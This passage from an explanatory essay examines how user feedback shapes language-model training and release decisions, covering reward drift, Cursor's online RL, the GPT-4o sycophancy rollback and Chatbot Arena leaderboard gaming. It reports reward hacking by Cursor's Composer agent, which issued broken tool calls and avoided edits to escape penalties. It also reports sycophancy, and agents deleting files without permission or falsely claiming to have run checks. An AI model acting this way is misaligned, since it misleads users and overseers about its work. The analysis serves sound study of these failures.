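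Version 12's main reward came from annotators, so its failure doesn't show that user signals make bad rewards. Nie and colleagues still cite it as a reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning. If annotators' rankings, which a company can check and filter, can lead to this kind of failure, noisier user signals probably can too.

### Feedback that goes out of date

Users say different things to a new model, so feedback on the old model may not apply. Nie and colleagues tested this with batches of comparisons from September to December 2024. In the batches below, annotators chatted with a character and chose the better reply at each turn. The table shows how often reward models correctly predicted their choices. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

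| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September reward model did no better than guessing on October's chats. It did somewhat better, at 56% to 58%, on later batches in which annotators judged replies in existing conversations. Nie and colleagues think live chats may change more from month to month or be harder to predict. Another possibility is that a reward model partly learns which of that month's chat models wrote the better replies, which would no longer help once the team replaced those models.

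Fresh conversations also produced better chat models. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from users of the latest version and the other on prompts from users of earlier versions. The copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth.

The model can also repeat a habit from its own past replies. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the model was copying emojis from earlier in the conversations. The reward model could also have favoured the cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis.

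A product collects reactions only to what it displays. *InitGen* (2026) describes the assistant on OPPO phones, which suggests questions to more than 150 million users a month and learns daily from their clicks. If the system wrongly filters out a suggestion, users never see it, so the system can't learn of the mistake from their clicks. Frequent updates can still work well by a company's own measure. The shopping site Taobao trains its search suggestions on clicks, and *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily updates raised the click rate throughout a ten-day test.

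Drift can also change who gives feedback. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want warmth and half want brevity, and each new version is warmer and drives away 10% of the remaining users who want brevity. After seven versions, the users who want brevity would make up about a third of the total. Average approval would rise even if nobody had changed their mind or received a better answer.

### How disagreement hides progress

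In a live product, usually only one person judges each answer. Nie and colleagues measured the effect of this by having three annotators judge each pair of replies in a set taken from real users' conversations. They trained two types of reward model, one that scored each reply separately and one that read both replies together, on three versions of the data. They tested the models against one randomly chosen annotator's verdict, and also on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed.

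| Training data | Separate scores, one verdict | Separate scores, all agreed | Read together, one verdict | Read together, all agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Only pairs where all three agreed | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three verdicts for every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random verdict for every pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

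Training seemed to achieve almost nothing when judged against labels from single annotators, but it raised accuracy by about four to six points on the pairs where all the annotators agreed. Noise in the test labels can hide progress. If an annotator picks the better reply 70% of the time, a real five-point improvement shows up as only two points.

The noise did little harm in training. Reward models that learned from one randomly chosen verdict per pair did about as well as those that learned only from unanimous pairs. This is encouraging for live products, where developers have only one verdict per pair, though users' mistakes may be less random than annotators'. Testing is harder, because a developer would have to pay other people to judge the same answers, as Meta did. Those tests would also leave out the pairs people disagree on.

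### Accepted code as a reward

Coding tools have a more concrete signal, because the user either keeps the code or doesn't. Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained it on whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion is worth

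$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

on average. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when users have more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Multiplying the two shows that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

The update rule needs reactions to the current model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects data on it within about two hours. In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for its coding agent, Composer, that produces a new version as often as every five hours. In a randomised test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

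Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its reward. The team had been discarding examples in which the agent called a tool, such as one for reading files, with an invalid command. The agent began issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded attempts carried no penalty. Later it asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it was penalised only for code it had written. The thumbs-up signals at Meta, by contrast, discouraged clarifying questions.

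The Composer team argues that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in a live product than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and object when it isn't. They treat each hack as a bug report. But the company's monitoring, not user complaints, revealed the sharp fall in editing. Users can object only to problems they notice, and Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Code with a security flaw that someone discovers months later would have counted as a success. The SWE-chat study gives reason to worry about this, since users kept more of the agents' code in the commits that had the most security flaws per line.

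GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally designed its Copilot autocomplete to get the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work, so it now also counts how many characters users accept and keep. An early attempt at reinforcement learning then produced suggestions that were too long and padded with comments, and GitHub had to penalise those.

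### When the rater wrote the question

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people rating the answers also asked the questions. Nearly all feedback from live products is of this kind. A made-up example shows how large the effect could be.

Suppose 30% of people hold a certain misconception. Raters who hold it choose an answer that endorses it 80% of the time, and other raters do so 20% of the time.

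| | Independent raters | People who wrote the question |
|---|---|---|
| Share who hold the misconception | 30% | 100% |
| Comparisons won by the endorsing answer | 38% | 80% |
| Resulting score gap | −0.49 | +1.39 |
| Endorsing answers after training (20% before, $\beta = 2$) | 9% | 80% |

The same model becomes more accurate with one group and much more sycophantic with the other. Balancing the questions politically wouldn't prevent this. Shapira and colleagues point out that if people on both sides reward agreement, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly whatever the user believes.

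The difference would be smaller if raters favoured agreement mainly because it sounds kinder. No published study appears to have tested the conjecture directly.

The closest evidence is in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI grader to measure how far answers in three public datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, visitors vote on answers to their own questions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers played the part of users. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values. The gap in the table is how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

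| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on all claims | +8.6 points | +10.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 points | +3.4 points | −2.3 points |
| Gap on high-stakes claims | +16.3 points | +2.9 points | +1.8 points |

The Arena results on invalid moral claims fit the conjecture. People who had made a bad moral argument, or misjudged a quarrel, tended to vote for the answer that took their side. But the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and models. In Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of comparisons, so annotators had fewer chances to favour agreement. Where the answers differed, the preferred one was more agreeable 52% of the time, against 59% in each of the other two datasets.

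Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable. In all three datasets, people favoured more agreeable answers to valid factual claims, where agreement is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. They add that a reward model could still learn to reward agreement from the valid claims, and then do the same for invalid ones. They didn't train any models on the data to test this.

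A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask people to write questions on which they hold firm opinions, then show the same pairs of answers to the writers and to independent raters. Training a separate reward model on each group's choices would show whether the difference between the groups carries over to the models. Some questions would need to be based on false beliefs, and the researchers could not tell the writers which ones, because people who know a belief is false no longer hold it.

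## User approval as a reason to release a model

Companies also use people's reactions to decide which models to release. A new model can pass its automated tests and still be unpleasant or unhelpful, so developers first show it to some users and check whether they like it. But if users favour agreeable answers, the same bias that entered the reward can make the finished model look like an improvement.

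### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT. Between its launch in May 2024 and the following spring, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company tested many small changes separately, then combined them into a single model.

The April 2025 update included changes to how the model used people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI then ran its usual checks:

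| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests before release | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that work into release tests. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

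OpenAI weighed users' approval against testers' unease and chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

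### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI published its explanation on May 2, within a week of the rollback. It knew what it had changed, what its tests had shown and why it had launched the update, but it was less sure why the model had become sycophantic and called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment".

According to that assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

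The episode therefore doesn't prove that thumbs-up clicks made ChatGPT sycophantic. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and compare the results. Its account describes no such test.

A made-up example shows that the explanation is at least possible. Suppose a starting model flatters users in 20% of its answers, the primary reward scores those answers one point lower than others, and the optimisation pressure is $\beta = 4$. Suppose also that three separate changes each raise the relative score of flattering answers by 0.4.

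| Changes included | Score of flattering answers relative to others | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.5% |
| One | −0.6 | 2% |
| Two | −0.2 | 10% |
| All three | +0.2 | 36% |

A team that tested each change alone would see flattery rise from 0.5% to 2%, which is easy to miss, but a model that combined the changes would flatter users in more than a third of its answers.

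### How a sound A/B test can mislead

An A/B test randomly assigns some users to the old version of a model and others to the new one, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the model.

Suppose users approve of 70% of the old version's rated answers and 72% of the new version's, with 10,000 independent ratings of each. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points, so users almost certainly like the new version more. But the whole improvement could come from 5% of conversations, where the new version endorses a bad plan and approval rises from 40% to 80%. Testing more users would measure the two-point gain more precisely but wouldn't show where it came from.

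OpenAI's A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other signals. The update had trained the model on the same kind of clicks, so a good result on them partly showed that the training had worked. A measure not used in training would be better evidence, unless users' preference for agreement affected it too.

Users also react to advice before they know how it turns out, so a short test records only their first reaction. For example, someone whom a chatbot encourages to quit a job may be delighted that day but regret quitting a month later.

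Random assignment in OpenAI's A/B tests was still useful, because the company could have sampled conversations from both groups and asked independent raters whether each answer endorsed a bad idea. OpenAI acknowledged that the tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

User feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI says it monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, in the two days after the rollout, but it doesn't say which signals changed its mind. A full release reaches many more people than a small test, and some of them will complain in their own words instead of clicking a button.

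### When to trust testers over users

The uneasy testers were right, but they hadn't identified the fault. A company that blocked every update that seemed slightly off to testers would block many good ones, so a sensible rule for blocking updates depends on how often testers are uneasy about models that turn out to be fine.

Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. In 100 updates, they would be uneasy about three faulty ones and 19 sound ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have about a 14% chance of being faulty. Delaying it would still be worthwhile if releasing a faulty update did more than about six times as much damage as holding back a sound one. When many people rely on a model for personal advice, delaying a sound update by a week probably does much less than a sixth of the damage of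 releasing a faulty one.

Testers could therefore be allowed to delay an update but not to cancel it. During the delay, colleagues could collect the answers that felt wrong, work out what they had in common and count how often the old and new versions gave them. For GPT-4o, this might have produced a measurement of sycophancy instead of only a vague complaint about tone.

The figures in this example are invented. The GPT-4o episode can't supply real ones, because testers' warnings usually become public only when they prove right. OpenAI could estimate the real rates by recording each tester's verdict before anyone sees the A/B results, then checking some months after release whether it was right.

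Users might have the authority, in Coyne's terms, to decide how their chatbot behaves. If so, a favourable A/B test would be a good reason to keep the update. OpenAI instead treats users' approval as evidence and considers itself responsible for interpreting it.

### How votes become a ranking

Developers can also measure approval on a public leaderboard. The best known, Chatbot Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is now a company called Arena. Visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models and can declare a tie. Some of the models are unreleased versions under code names. In 2025 the company, then called LMArena, said these versions help developers "learn about what to release publicly".

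Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes rather than counting wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It reports the scores on a scale like the one used for chess players, where every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of their comparisons.

In the first week of September 2026, the top ten text models scored between 1492 and 1507, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At those scores, the leader would beat the tenth-place model only about 52% of the time.

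For these scores to be reliable, the comparisons also have to be a fair sample, and a chain of comparisons has to connect every model to every other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that, of 243 models, the site had almost stopped showing 205 to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Scores can become unreliable if voters rarely compare old models with new ones, or if the prompts change after a model is removed.

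### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh and colleagues' main finding was that a developer could privately test several versions of a model on the site, compare their scores, and release only the one that did best. In early 2025, Meta tested at least 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten.

The highest of many scores is usually too high, because every score contains some luck. If opponents are evenly matched, the standard error of a score based on $n$ votes is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. The table shows estimates, based on this error, of how much the best score would exceed the true one if every version were equally good.

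| Versions tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

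LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' margins of error, around 20 points each, overlapped. They did, and a 17-point gap is unsurprising with such margins. But the objection doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer free to publish only one of the two scores would still choose 1069.

The dispute over the size of the effect is easier to settle. Singh and colleagues give two figures for the gain in their simulation: about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

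LMArena called such gains minimal. An 11-point lead means winning only 51.6% of comparisons, but in September 2026 an extra 11 points would have moved the model in 20th place, with a score of 1482, into the top ten.

On leaderboards where every model answers the same fixed questions, a developer who privately tests several versions and picks the best scorer benefits less from luck if the versions are similar, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 similar versions may need no more correction than five to 19 independent ones. They also checked 394 claims that one model was better than the one ranked just below it on such a leaderboard. For 391 of them, the evidence was too weak even assuming no private testing. Readers of that leaderboard would therefore go wrong more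 often by trusting small gaps in score than by overlooking private tests.

### What more votes can't correct

LMArena also argued that the advantage from luck disappears as new people vote on the released model. That is true, but if one of 27 versions wins because it flatters people, it will probably keep its advantage, since new voters will probably like the flattery too. Choosing the most popular version is a form of best-of-$N$ selection, with public votes in place of the reward model's scores.

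LMArena considers it good that the site helps developers find their best models, and someone who trusts the votes would agree. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by the company's reply because he thinks private testing encourages developers to game the ranking and hides how good they are at building useful models. In an earlier post, Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference.

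Developers can also train on the prompts and votes they receive from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would gain among real voters.

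The operators have tried to correct for some of what voters like. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, added a ranking that adjusts for an answer's length and its use of headings, bold type and lists. In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a default weight of 25%. AI agents check claims in a sample of answers against the web. They judged 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations to be true. Answers contained five claims on average, so there were about two false claims in every three answers.

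Arena describes people's preferences and factual accuracy as "largely orthogonal", meaning that a model's popularity is a poor guide to its accuracy. Most of the top models by votes lose points as accuracy gets more weight. This result fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers miss errors, though it depends on how accurate the AI agents themselves are. The new ranking would miss much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, because a reply that encourages someone to act on impulse may contain no checkable claims.

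Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately, see the results and withdraw a version early. If a developer releases a model it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In 2025, Arena planned to do this only when a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The wider rule deals with scores that were high by luck, but developers can still choose the version that voters like most.

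Both sides of the dispute had something at stake. Many of Singh's co-authors worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena's ranking, as the paper disclosed. Arena sells detailed evaluations to the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena has a reason to please its customers, though a ranking that nobody trusted would be worth little to them.

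Arena has also started to measure things that users don't vote on. In June 2026, it launched a ranking of AI agents that randomly assigns models to people's tasks. The ranking initially combined five signals. Three were based on whether users marked a task as successful, praised the work or accepted a correction. The other two measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

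In October, Arena published an Alignment Index based on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. It covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims that a task is finished. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. A user who believed such a claim might well have approved of the work.

### Rules that can overrule users

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. Volunteers may like the product more than most people do, so their approval would be weak evidence on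 its own.

If a sycophancy test can block a launch, a model that fails it doesn't ship, however much users like it. When the test score is instead averaged with user approval, a large enough rise in approval can make up for any amount of sycophancy.

A test for flattery needs a limit on how often a model may flatter users and enough prompts to detect when a model exceeds it. Suppose the old version flatters users on 10% of test prompts and the new one does so on 12%. A developer would need about 3,800 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 500 prompts for each, the developer usually couldn't distinguish the difference from chance.

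The limit should also stay fixed from one update to the next. If each new version only has to be about as good as the last, five updates that each add two percentage points would raise flattery from 10% to 20% without any of them failing. Meta capped how far each version of its chat characters could outscore the previous one, and that cap has the same weakness.

Testers' impressions are harder to turn into a rule, and OpenAI hasn't said how much unease is enough to stop a launch. It would have faced the same difficulty in April 2025 even under this policy, because its testers felt only that the model was slightly off. A dedicated sycophancy test would have been more likely to stop the update, but it wouldn't detect other faults that nobody has thought to measure.

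Cox reports that in Project Lily, OpenAI now also has hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations and rate the answers, partly on whether they are too sycophantic. These raters didn't write the questions, so if Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, they should be less inclined than the users to reward agreement. But when a user describes a quarrel, the raters still read only that user's side, and OpenAI relies on them not to have a chatbot do the rating.

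Public evidence doesn't yet show whether any of this has reduced sycophancy. Cox's reporting includes no figures on it, and Chi and colleagues' study of GPT-5.6 did not compare it with an earlier model. OpenAI could settle this by giving the withdrawn version of GPT-4o and each later model the same prompts and having the same independent raters judge the answers. It could also publish how many launches its new rules have delayed. A count of zero would be hard to interpret without the test results, because it could mean that the models had improved or that the limits were too loose.
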